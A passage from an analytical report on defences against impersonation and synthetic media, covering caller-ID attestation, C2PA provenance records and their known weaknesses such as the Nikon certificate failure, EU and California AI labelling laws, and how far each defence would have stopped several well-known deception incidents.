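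The caller-name proposal addresses a different weakness. The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) acknowledges that STIR/SHAKEN can help show that a number is spoofed but doesn't tell people who is calling. People who see a tick beside an unfamiliar number may assume the caller is trustworthy, much as some X users misread the blue badge. A verified name would make it easier to spot a fraudster who rents a number and claims to be from Harbour Bank, provided the phone displayed the renter's real name.

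But the same companies would check the names. If a company that gives an A to anybody also accepts any name, the screen could show "Harbour Bank" with an official-looking mark, which would be worse than showing an unknown number. Several companies told the FCC to fix the grades first, and that seems the right order.

Better checks on customers could also reduce privacy. The FCC's April proposal would have telephone companies collect at least a name, a physical address, a government identification number and another phone number from each new or renewing customer. Bode (2026), a critic of the FCC, reports in *shaken/stir* that 16 groups have warned about the effect on privacy, and thinks the information would help government surveillance. People with good reasons to hide, such as someone escaping a violent partner, could find it harder to get an anonymous prepaid phone. The checks would stop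 fewer fraudsters if it were easy to use stolen identities or go through a company that doesn't comply.

The two most recent measures try to put pressure on the companies themselves. *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance* (Keith, 2026) describes a public rating that would let customers compare companies, but robocallers might choose a company because of its poor score. The ratings could be more useful to the companies that receive calls, which could refuse traffic from the worst-rated companies. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC went further with the Chinese companies in November, citing both scam calls and espionage.

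### Messaging apps and texts

These checks don't cover messages on WhatsApp or Signal, which don't use the email system or the telephone network's call signatures. When someone opens an account, the app sends a code to the phone number they give to check that they control it. It doesn't check the display name or photograph, so impostors could pose as Marco Rubio on Signal and as WPP's chief executive on WhatsApp.

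The apps' encryption keeps outsiders from reading a conversation, but it doesn't show who is at the other end. Both apps let two people compare a security code, preferably face to face, to confirm that they are connected to each other's devices. The code changes if an intruder registers one person's number on another phone, so a change can be a warning. But it also changes when a friend buys a new phone, which is much more common, and most people probably ignore the change.

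STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover ordinary text messages either, so it didn't check the fake road toll demands that many Americans reported in 2025. Fraudsters can also use several channels at once. TNS describes how, after a ransomware attack disabled the systems of Kettering Health, an American hospital group, fraudsters used automated calls and texts to try to get patients' card details. Blocking the calls would not have stopped the texts. The patients knew the hospital really did have a problem, which made the requests more plausible.

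## Signed records of where media came from

The checks on email and phone calls stop working when a message leaves its channel. If someone saves a picture attached to an email and posts it in a neighbourhood chat, the email's DKIM signature doesn't go with it. A signed provenance record belongs to the file, so in principle it can travel with the picture from one channel to the next. The C2PA coalition, which has over 300 members, calls the records in its standard Content Credentials.

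### What a record contains

Version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA (2026) published in January, sets out how a program builds a record, whether it runs in a camera, a photo editor or an image generator. (Version 2.4 followed in April.)

1. The program writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. They can cover the device, the time and place, a thumbnail and whether AI was involved. Every new record has to list at least one action, such as "created" or "edited".
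2. It computes a hash of the file and stores it as another assertion. C2PA calls this the hard binding, because the hash stops matching if anyone changes a protected part of the file.
3. It lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a short document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and adds the certificate that goes with the key.

If a forger changes the date in one assertion, that assertion no longer matches the claim. Changing the claim to match invalidates the signature, and only the holder of the private key can make a new one.

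A checking program, or validator, sorts records into three grades. A well-formed record follows the rules of the format. A valid record also has a matching signature, made while the signer's certificate was in date, and the validator hasn't found that the issuer revoked (cancelled) the certificate. A trusted record also has a certificate that traces back to an issuer on a trust list. The word "valid" can mislead, because a valid record may use a certificate that a fraudster issued to themselves.

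A record is ordinarily signed by the camera or software, not the photographer. The core standard leaves out the identity of people and organisations, which C2PA says respects their privacy. The official trust list consists of authorities that certify hardware and software, and the blogger Sean Goedecke counted only 26 certificates on it. Validators must use this list but may add others, and users may keep a personal "address book" of signers they know. Two validators can therefore grade the same record differently even when both work correctly.

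The first products relied on an interim trust list, which its maintainers froze on 1 January 2026, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. Products now get their certificates through a conformance programme that C2PA opened in 2025. The maker signs a legal agreement and supplies evidence that the product meets the specification and a set of security requirements (C2PA, 2025). The certificate includes a security level, so a validator can tell a well-protected signing system from a weaker one. In the first phase, though, makers only had to declare that they met the requirements, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly, according to Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025).

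### One photograph from camera to feed

Suppose the town's water really is contaminated, and a photographer from the local newspaper takes a picture of workers in protective suits at the reservoir. The camera works with a system that Canon (2026) announced for news organisations in May. The system issues certificates, adds timestamps and checks a picture's history.

The camera writes the record and signs it. An outside authority then provides a timestamp by signing the time at which it received a hash, which shows that the record existed by then. If the camera is offline, the newsroom can add the timestamp later, as long as the camera's certificate hasn't expired. A viewer can then conclude that a particular kind of camera produced exactly this file. But the workers might still be on a training exercise, and a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen.

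The picture editor then crops the photograph and brightens it. The new file has a different hash, so the editing program creates a second record, signed with its own key. This record lists the changes, names the original as the new picture's "parent", and normally includes a copy of the camera's record. The editing program checked the original when the editor added it, and stored the result. A reader can't usually repeat that check, because the new file doesn't usually include the original pixels. If the editor had cropped the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the history would have a gap, and whoever signed the next record would implicitly vouch for the crop.

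Before publication, the newspaper may want to remove the exact location or add a timestamp without changing the picture. It can do this with a short extra record, which C2PA calls an update manifest. Anyone who removes a statement has to record that something was removed.

Finally, the newspaper posts the picture on a social platform, which shrinks it to load faster. The hash no longer matches, and unless the platform writes its own record, the chain ends there. C2PA says that platforms routinely remove or corrupt records in this way. Some do show part of the history. In 2024, YouTube began using the standard to label some videos "Captured with a camera" in a section called "How this content was made", according to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024).

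| Stage | Signer | What a viewer can conclude from a trusted record | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | The camera | This kind of camera made the file | Who took the picture, and whether the scene was what it seems |
| Editing program | The program | The program made the listed changes to a picture with a camera record | Whether the changes altered the meaning |
| Newspaper | The newspaper, if it has its own certificate | The newspaper issued the file | Whether the newspaper got the story right |
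| Platform that keeps the record | Nobody new | The same as before | Whether the account that posted the picture has anything to do with the newspaper |
| Platform that strips it | Nobody | Nothing | Everything |

The row about the platform that keeps the record matters most for impersonation. A stranger could open an account in the newspaper's name, post its signed photograph and write that the contamination had spread to the next town. The photograph would still have a genuine record, even though the caption was false. C2PA's explainer describes how a platform could use the record to confirm that a news video came from the same source that posted it, which would catch the stranger. The platform has to make that comparison itself, because a record contains nothing about the accounts that later post the file.

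### Finding the record of a stripped file

C2PA has two ways to reconnect a file with a lost record, but only if somebody stored a copy of the record in an online repository. One is an invisible watermark, a slight change to the pixels that encodes an identifying number. A program can read the number and use it to look up the record. The other is a fingerprint, which a program computes from the picture's general appearance and compares with stored ones. A fingerprint needs no change to the picture, but it finds near matches rather than exact ones, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result.

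A recovered record is often weaker evidence than an attached one. If a watermark survives when the platform shrinks the reservoir photograph, it leads to the newspaper's record, but the hash there is for the full-size file and won't match the smaller copy. The viewer can tell that the picture probably comes from the newspaper's photograph, but not whether somebody has since painted out a worker.

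*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) lists the results a validator might get after various attacks and errors. The study was done for Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA. It covers the most favourable case, in which a secure online system makes and signs a file and adds a watermark and a fingerprint. Of the 60 combinations of results, 20 justified high confidence. In all 20, either the attached record checked out or the watermark led to a stored record whose hash matched the file. Fingerprints never gave high confidence by themselves.

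The 20 out of 60 are kinds of result, not files. Young and colleagues expect that most files will have nothing to find for now. They advise websites to show the public only high-confidence results by default and to give weaker signals to investigators. A platform that shrinks every upload would then have little to show unless it signed its own record, which they also suggest.

They are more pessimistic about cameras, because the owner of an ordinary offline camera can spend unlimited time trying to make it sign something false. They think high confidence is out of reach until makers put the signing key in a protected part of the hardware. They also expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat records, watermarks and fingerprints.

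### Letting a named organisation sign

The Creator Assertions Working Group, which writes extensions to the standard, has designed an identity assertion for people and organisations who want to put their name to a file. The named party signs a small package of hashes that point to other statements in the record, such as the one that ties the record to the picture. The camera's or program's signature stays in place. The group's *Identity Assertion* treats the two signatures as independent, since one attests to how a product made the file and the other to a named party's connection with it.

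If the water company signed its notices this way, a resident could check the company's signature on a notice whoever forwarded it, which neither an account badge nor a DKIM signature makes possible.

Somebody still has to decide which signatures belong to which organisations. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, does this by keeping a list of verified publishers. It has added the news agency Agence France-Presse and the broadcasters France Télévisions and RTÉ, among others. A forger who imitates Euronews might obtain a certificate for a company with a similar name, but shouldn't get on the list.

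This brings file records close to email authentication, but they lack two things that DMARC provides. The standard has no check that the signer matches the account name a platform shows, and it gives a newspaper no way to tell platforms to refuse unsigned pictures with its logo. Version 2.3 extended records to plain text documents and live video, but text typed directly into a social media post still has no file to sign.

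Signed identity also has a drawback for people who need to stay anonymous. The standard lets users leave out their names and remove sensitive details, but World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that companies building products with the standard could override these protections. It notes that C2PA's own study of possible harms mentions loss of control over personal information and forced suppression of speech.

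### The Nikon certificates

The first serious public failure involved the Nikon Z6 III. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let the camera sign photographs, as part of a service aimed mainly at media organisations. Photographer Adam Horshack soon found that the camera would combine several raw images into one photograph and sign the result even if one of them came from a camera without the signing function. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported the flaw on 4 September and noted that Nikon described the feature as a beta. Horshack also got the camera to sign an AI-generated image.

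Nikon confirmed the fault the same day and then suspended the service, according to an email to users quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). It also said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports. The camera had signed a picture it hadn't taken, and the signature would have passed any check because nobody had broken it or stolen the key. Revoking every certificate also left honest photographs that users had signed since the launch without a valid certificate.

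Nikon switched off its own checking site for all its cameras, but heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* notes that other sites went on accepting the forgeries. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date the revocation of the camera's certificate to November 2025. Months later, they gave Horshack's AI image to two validators from the conformance programme. Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid and the other, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

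The standard lets validators keep accepting a signature after the issuer revokes the certificate, if a timestamp shows that the signature came first. This makes sense if a thief steals a key in its third year, because pictures signed in the first two years are still sound. But Nikon's fault was there from the launch, so a forgery with a genuine timestamp from the first week would have met this test, and even a careful validator could have accepted it.

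### What the critics found

The Nikon test is part of a wider security analysis. Krawetz is a security researcher and long-standing critic of C2PA, and most of his co-authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They conclude that the specification doesn't achieve even its own two security aims, revealing any tampering with a record and any change to the protected parts of a file.

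C2PA deliberately made it optional for validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked, because the usual check asks the issuer online and could reveal what the user is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues object to this. They want to make the check compulsory and let validators download the issuer's complete list of revoked certificates, which would reveal much less. That seems a good answer to the privacy worry, but the specification forbids such lists.

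They also found that they could replace a record's timestamp without a validator detecting the change, because nothing in the signed part refers to the timestamp. The standard lets a program leave parts of a file outside the hash so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left the location of its photographs outside the hash. The researchers changed the location in one photograph, and a validator from the conformance programme displayed the false location without a warning.

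These two findings matter because a signed record can expose a false caption on genuine footage only through the date and place it records, and the researchers managed to falsify both.

Signed records can also stop validating over time. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file, partly because certificates expire. US federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a record could fail validation while they are still required to keep it. C2PA's remedy depends on the archive adding a trusted timestamp before the certificate expires.

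C2PA had answered some earlier criticism in 2025. It pointed out that other systems have used the same type of certificate for over 30 years, and it distinguished faults in the specification from faults in products. The Nikon failure was clearly a product fault, but the optional revocation check and the detachable timestamp are part of the specification, so the distinction doesn't answer criticism of them. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 and the Pixel phone include some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addresses none of their concerns.

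They call C2PA a promising idea that nobody should yet rely on for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Their tests show what a determined forger could do, but not how often anyone has done it. At present, most forgers would find it easier to publish the fake with no record at all.

### Honest pictures without a record

Supporters of C2PA reply that its main purpose is to let publishers prove what is theirs. If a forger clones a newspaper's page, the real newspaper can point to its signed photographs, and a reader who knows the newspaper can confirm that they came from it unaltered. Young and colleagues expect attention to shift from spotting fakes to certifying genuine material, and several recent cameras and phones can already sign pictures. This benefit doesn't require forgers to cooperate, but it does require readers to check the signatures or platforms to check for them.

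Some supporters expect more. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has called deepfakes "a solvable problem" and compared C2PA with HTTPS, the secure connection that people now expect from their bank's website. flyingpenguin's *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes* objects that HTTPS is a yes-or-no check of a certificate, which is much simpler than determining whether a picture is genuine. Adoption also differs. A bank's page without HTTPS is alarming because nearly every bank has it, while most genuine photographs have no C2PA record.

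Suppose 1,000 pictures circulate in the town, 100 of them are fakes, and no fake has a trusted record.

| Genuine pictures with a record | Genuine pictures without one | Fakes | Chance that a picture without a record is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 | 100 | About 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | About 18% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | About 69% |

If 100 of 1,000 pictures are fake and few pictures have records, viewers learn almost nothing from a missing record, because the chance that the picture is fake stays close to 10%. When 95% of genuine pictures have a record, a missing one is strong grounds for suspicion, which also falls on the owners of the 45 genuine pictures without one. They may have an old phone, or have sent the picture through an app that strips records. Young and colleagues mention people who film atrocities without access to tools that create records. C2PA says it doesn't want a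 two-tier system, but its answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials begins with "Maybe".

A record can even help discredit a genuine photograph. In one attack that Young and colleagues describe, somebody takes a real picture, uses an AI tool to make a trivial change and passes the result on. The new record accurately states that AI modified part of the image. A platform that reduces this to an "AI" label would lead viewers to dismiss a genuine picture. If the platform instead showed a thumbnail of the original and the part that changed, viewers could see that the edit didn't matter.

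An attacker could also remove the signed record from an AI image and sign the image again as a camera photograph, using a certificate stolen from somebody's device. Validators would catch this only if somebody had reported the theft and the trust list was up to date.

It is much less clear how viewers interpret these displays than how the signatures work. Young and colleagues left detailed studies of users to later work. They found that platforms show provenance in "vastly different" ways, and they want C2PA to base its display rules on research. In related experiments, over half the people who watched Wegmann and colleagues' unaltered recording thought it was altered or weren't sure, and many X users thought a paid badge meant that an account holder's identity had been checked. So viewers could easily take a label about a file's history as a judgment on whether the story is true.

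### What the law now requires

Most of the new legal duties fall on the companies that make AI generators. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires them to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. The requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation postponed the date for systems already on the market to 2 December, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. That regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

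Those who use the generators have a different duty. Since 2 August, they have had to clearly label deepfakes and AI-generated text they publish on matters of public interest, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) from the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with some leniency for smaller companies.

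The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, one part covers how providers should mark content and make it detectable, and the other covers how users of AI systems should label deepfakes and text. The Commission and the board of national AI regulators have judged the code adequate. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* notes that signatories can rely on it to show compliance, which is useful because national authorities may read Article 50 differently.

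California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August, after lawmakers delayed it from January. It applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free tool that detects their own output. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Only public authorities can sue, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

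Later phases of the Act deal with the rest of the file's journey:

- From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data in the content they distribute, keep it where technically feasible and let users inspect it.
- From the same date, sites that host AI generators may not knowingly offer ones that leave out the required disclosures.
- From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders for sale in California must give users the option of adding a hidden record to what they capture.

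The platform rule addresses the step where the reservoir photograph lost its record. But Young and colleagues worry that because the rule covers data in any widely adopted format, it may extend to ordinary photo metadata, which anyone can edit. Platforms might then show unsigned and falsified details beside signed ones.

They also doubt that providers can make disclosures "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which the law requires only as far as is technically feasible. Novices can remove visible marks, and skilled attackers can remove invisible ones. Some California lawmakers seem to share part of this doubt. When the Act took effect, they were considering a rewrite, Senate Bill 1000, whose findings describe provenance technology as still developing.

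Both laws mainly require marks of AI origin. California's hidden disclosure must include details such as the provider's name, the version of the AI system and the date of creation, so it identifies the company behind the generator, not the person who typed the request. The EU's mark shows only that the content is artificial. South Korea's AI Basic Act and China's rules on "deep synthesis" likewise require notices or labels about AI. California's platform rule could help identify a speaker indirectly, because a platform that keeps a file's signed record also keeps any identity assertion in it, but the rule does not require a bank or a newspaper to sign its media.

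Suppose an employee of the water company uses an AI design tool to lay out a genuine notice about contaminated water, and a fraudster uses the same tool to forge one. If the tool complies with the law, it puts the same AI mark on both notices. If the fraudster types the forgery in a word processor instead, only the genuine notice has the mark.

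## Testing each defence against the incidents

Labelling every AI image would not have helped people who read AP's hijacked account, and accurate badges on X would not have helped the employee at Arup. The fairest way to test each defence is to assume that it works as well as it can. We therefore assume that image generators write signed C2PA records, that platforms keep them, and that viewers see a label when a record shows that AI was used. We also assume that platforms give badges only to accounts whose named holder they have confirmed, that domain owners have a DMARC policy of "reject", and that telephone companies grade calls correctly. A call-back means that, before acting, a person contacts the supposed sender by a route they already knew or checks the sender's own website. "Yes" means that the defence would probably have prevented most of the harm.

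| Incident | AI-made media | Borrowed source and method | C2PA label | Checked badge | Sender authentication | Call-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP post, 2013 | No | AP; hijacked account | No | No | No | Too slow |
| Eli Lilly post, 2022 | No | Eli Lilly; imitation account | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pentagon image, 2023 | Probably | Mostly none; one account imitated Bloomberg | Perhaps | Hardly | No | Too slow |
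| *Washington Post* clone (Doppelganger) | In some adverts | The newspaper; lookalike domain | No | No | No | Yes |
| SEC post, 2024 | No | SEC; hijacked account | No | No | No | Too slow |
| Arup, 2024 | Yes | Finance chief and colleagues; cloned faces and voices | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |
| Biden call, 2024 | Yes | Biden, by cloned voice; a local politician, by spoofed number | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
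| Rubio messages, 2025 | Yes | Rubio; cloned voice and display name | No | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| BBC clip about Flydubai, 2026 | Yes | BBC and its newsreader; altered footage | Perhaps | No | No | Yes |

This comparison understates the value of sender authentication, because forged emails that DMARC blocks never become incidents and so don't appear in a list of famous deceptions. It also overstates the value of call-backs, because the table assumes that somebody makes the call, which at Arup happened only after the money had gone.

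### The arguable cells

The AP, Pentagon and SEC posts moved prices before most people could have checked them. Shares were already down when the fire captain in Arlington got his first call about the Pentagon. Traders also have a reason not to wait, because if they check first and the news turns out to be true, they miss the best price, whereas an accounts clerk who delays a transfer by an hour usually loses nothing.

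None of the four defences would have helped much with the two hijacked accounts, but better login security might have. Multi-factor authentication would probably have kept the intruder out of the SEC's account, provided the second factor didn't rely on the stolen phone number.

The Pentagon image would have carried a C2PA label only if the generator had written a record and every copy made between Facebook and Twitter had kept it. Whoever made the picture could also have used Photoshop instead of a generator. An identity check would have taken the badge away from "Bloomberg Feed", but OSINTdefender, which posted the image earlier, could have passed one under its owner's real name.

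The BBC clip carried a faint AI watermark, and people shared it anyway. A clear label from the platform might have worked better. But the forger had altered genuine footage, so the label would have had to explain that AI changed the newsreader's words rather than something else, such as the subtitles. The cloned newspaper page is a harder case for C2PA. If *The Washington Post* had signed its photographs and the forgers had copied the files unchanged, the photographs on the counterfeit page would still have had valid records.

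Two of Arup's cells are uncertain because the public accounts leave out details. Meeting software can label participants who sign in from outside the company. If it labelled the fake finance chief, the employee on the call could have noticed. If the first message was an email that forged Arup's exact domain, DMARC should have stopped it, but an email from a lookalike domain would have passed.

The Biden call should have received a B-level attestation at best, which wouldn't have blocked it. Calling the number back would have reached a household that knew nothing about the recording. But few voters would call back about a message that only asked them to stay at home.

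Signal had no badge to check in the Rubio case. If it had introduced one and the impostor's account lacked it, how suspicious a foreign minister should have been would depend on how many real officials had the badge by then.

### How much a missing mark reveals

The odds that an item is fake are the number of fakes divided by the number of genuine items. Let c be the share of genuine items that carry a valid mark and f the share of fakes that do. A fraction 1−f of fakes and 1−c of genuine items lack a valid mark, so a missing mark multiplies the odds that an item is fake by (1−f)/(1−c). A valid mark multiplies them by f/c.

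| c | f | A missing mark multiplies the odds by | Chance that an unmarked item is fake | Chance that a marked item is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.1 | 11% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 69% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 11% | 9% |

The percentages assume that 10% of items are fake before anyone looks for a mark. In the top row, few genuine items have a mark and no fakes do, which is roughly the situation with C2PA if one ignores forged records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls a C2PA record "silent when absent". The calculation gives nearly the same answer, since a missing record raises the odds that an item is fake by only a tenth, which shouldn't change anyone's mind. A record that is present is still strong evidence that the item is genuine.

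In the bottom row, the mark looks well established because over half of genuine items have it, but half of the fakes have it too. A missing mark is exactly as uninformative as in the top row, and a present one is nearly uninformative too. A badge that impostors can buy gradually approaches this case. Wider adoption of a mark doesn't help if fraudsters adopt it at about the same rate.

Telephone grades fall in between. Based on the shares that TransNexus published for August 2026, about 72% of the ordinary calls that had a grade received an A, compared with about 39% of the robocalls. The odds that a call was a robocall were therefore about 2.2 times higher if it lacked an A. That is useful for a company deciding which calls to examine, but far too weak for blocking them.

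### Why DMARC can act on absence

Too many honest messages fail authentication for a mail provider to refuse every message that fails. DMARC lets the provider decide separately for each domain. Once the invented Harbour Bank has fixed its settings and published a "reject" policy, c is close to 1 and f is close to 0 for messages that display its exact address.

By making the declaration, the owner also accepts that some genuine messages will be rejected. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive in the bank's name, 100 of them are forgeries, and 2% of the 9,900 genuine ones fail the check because somebody forwarded them. Failing the check multiplies the odds that a message is forged by 50, yet the server would reject 198 genuine messages along with the 100 forgeries. A provider would find rejecting them all hard to defend if it were acting on its own guess, but it can do it because the bank, which sent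 the genuine messages, has asked it to.

A publisher could make a similar declaration, for example that it has signed every video it has released since a certain date, and that platforms should mark unsigned ones as unconfirmed. Several things would have to change for this to work.

- **Platforms must know whose declaration to look up.** An email names its supposed domain in a field that software can read. The Flydubai clip named the BBC only through a logo, a studio and a familiar face. A platform would need software that recognises these, and a forger could alter the logo just enough to escape it.
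- **The publisher must sign nearly everything.** That includes live broadcasts, reporters' phone footage and clips supplied to partners. The archive is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a publisher can add signed records to older media afterwards, as Young and colleagues note.
- **The signature must survive sharing.** If the BBC signed every clip but only 40% of the genuine copies in circulation kept the record, c would be 0.4 and a missing mark would multiply the odds by only about 1.7. At 95% it would be 20.
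- **Honest copying needs an exception.** People film their televisions, and critics and satirists quote clips. These are the equivalent of forwarded mail, so a label such as "not confirmed by the BBC" would be safer than removal.

Publishers would also want reports like DMARC's, to see what circulates in their name before committing themselves. Even a complete system of this kind would not address fakes that aren't attributed to a publisher.

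Research on labels suggests that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) calls this the implied truth effect and notes that it persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, but also more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

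This is a real drawback, because genuine pictures with false captions are still the most common kind of misleading picture. They never carry an AI label, so the absence of one doesn't show whether the caption is true. *Unspectacular Feed* also reports that labels warning that a picture could mislead discouraged sharing more than labels describing how it was made. But someone has to judge each picture before applying such a warning, and a signed record can't make that judgement.

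### What the case collections can and can't show

The nine incidents are a poor sample because people remember them for moving a price, embarrassing an official or involving a huge sum. Several researchers have instead collected cases by a rule, which is better, but each rule misses some cases.

The 112 fakes from Full Fact's files come from a joint project with the University of Westminster and date from January 2025 to March 2026. The assessors judged 94 of them substantively false or misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. Of the 112, 46 had the potential to contribute to a specific harm. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* groups the possible harms into eight fields, ranging from vigilante violence to changes in political attitudes. It lists 39 outcomes that could affect a large part of society, ten that could affect members of a particular group, eight that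 could affect individuals generally, such as scam victims, and one that could affect a specific person. These add up to 58, so some of the 46 fakes must count under more than one heading.

These judgements rest on a model by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a former journalist who founded the fact-checking organisation Africa Check. Cunliffe-Jones (2026) bases an item's potential for harm on how false it is, how accurate it seems to its audience, and whether that audience has the capacity and motivation to act. A realistic image and a trusted name would both raise perceived accuracy, so the model counts them under the same factor and could treat the contamination notice with the fake photograph and the one with the water company's name identically. Treating them alike is reasonable for fact-checkers deciding what to check first, and CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify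 false claims* reports that a six-month trial in 2024 found the model helpful for this purpose.

How the items were selected matters just as much. The collection includes only items that involved AI, so it leaves out any hijacked account that posted plain text, however much damage it did. Items also had to attract Full Fact's attention, and Full Fact describes the set as a snapshot.

An older collection led to a more sceptical conclusion about AI. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections that *WIRED* had recorded. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some were parodies, and in others a candidate openly used AI to translate a speech. One candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters.

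For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, and the estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education charity, in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down clips and misleading cuts, outnumbered AI content about the US election by seven to one.

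Kapoor and Narayanan argue that Kramer could have hired an impersonator for the Biden call, and that the trick worked only on someone who believed the president was phoning them personally. They are probably right about the impersonator, since Kramer's clone cost about $150. Their second claim seems too strong. Campaigns often send recorded messages, so a voter only had to believe that Biden had recorded one.

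Their explanation is that people accept misinformation that fits what they already think, so its quality matters less. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes part of this, arguing that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote a candidate, because hidden and hostile uses carry legal and reputational risks. If so, convincing fakes were scarce in 2024 partly because people with something to lose held back, and the scarcity is weaker evidence of how well such fakes would work for people with nothing to lose.

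The 78 cases are weak evidence on whether source or realism matters more. Kapoor and Narayanan sorted them by intent and cost, and *WIRED*'s list included only cases that used AI. They also set aside the four financial scams, where they accept that more sophisticated videos could be more convincing. The cases date from 2024, before the current video generators, so the cost comparison may no longer hold for long, detailed scenes.

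The taxonomy from Google DeepMind and its collaborators comes closest to separating the two risks. Marchal and colleagues classified the Biden call as impersonation and the Pentagon image as falsification, and they recorded the apparent goal of each case as well as the tactic.

| Tactic, in 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024 | Times used for fraud | Times used to shape opinion |
|---|---|---|
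| Impersonating a real person | 22 | 20 |
| Falsifying events, places or documents | 1 | 14 |
| Counterfeiting a brand or original work | 2 | 0 |

The sharp contrast in the fraud column fits the documented frauds, in which victims paid because of who seemed to be asking. However, a case can count under several tactics, and the sample comes from news reports, which favour sensational incidents and miss covert ones. The scheme also has no category for the account that posts a fake, so the Pentagon image counts as a falsification whether a stranger posted it or an account calling itself Bloomberg did.

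Counterfeits appear only three times in Marchal and colleagues' collection, while NewsGuard found 906 fake reports in the names of real news outlets. The gap is partly because the two cover different periods, but mostly because NewsGuard looked for stolen brands while Marchal and colleagues looked for AI use.

Suppose that 100 deceptions reach the water company's town. In 60, someone uses the company's name without AI, in ten someone uses the name with an AI image, and in 30 a stranger posts an AI image without the name. A researcher who collects AI fakes finds 40 cases and concludes that a quarter involve impersonation. A researcher who collects impersonations finds 70 and concludes that a seventh involve AI. Both have counted correctly, but neither has seen all 100 cases, so neither can tell that 70% of them used the company's name.

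Part of the remedy is to collect misleading posts of every kind. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025) compared AI-generated posts with the rest among 91,452 posts on X that Community Notes had flagged, and found that the AI-generated ones were more often entertainment. Comparing posts that impersonate a source with posts that don't would also require data on each post's apparent source.

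### Harms that need no borrowed institution

The case that realism matters is strongest in incidents that involve no trusted institution. A defence that checks senders does little to help there, however well it works.

**Sexual deepfakes.** Someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate or a colleague isn't borrowing that person's credibility. Marchal and colleagues count 24 instances of non-consensual sexual imagery of adults. Most often the makers wanted money, for example from selling images of celebrities or charging to "undress" people in photographs. The other main motive was harassment, and all the victims in those cases were women or girls, including high-school students.

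None of the four defences in the table would have protected them. An accurate "made with AI" label may limit damage to the victim's reputation, but the humiliation doesn't depend on anybody believing the image. The harm comes from the likeness more than from deception, although a lifelike image is probably worse than a crude one and easier to mistake for a real one. Protection has to come from the generator refusing the request or a platform removing the image. Kapoor and Narayanan, who think people exaggerate the threat to elections, count such images among AI's real dangers.

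**Forged evidence.** A forged recording can also be persuasive because it seems to expose someone's misconduct. Suppose an anonymous account posts a recording in which the water company's director admits to hiding test results. Listeners don't need to trust the account, because the director seems to be confessing. Marchal and colleagues mention high-school students who cloned their principal's voice to make a racist recording.

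Call-backs are much weaker here than they were against fraud. At Arup, the real finance chief would have had no reason to disown a real payment, so a denial would have shown that the request was fake. The water company's director would deny the recording if it were fake, and very likely also if it were genuine, so residents can learn almost nothing from a denial. They need other evidence, such as the original file, accounts from other people who were in the room, or the test results.

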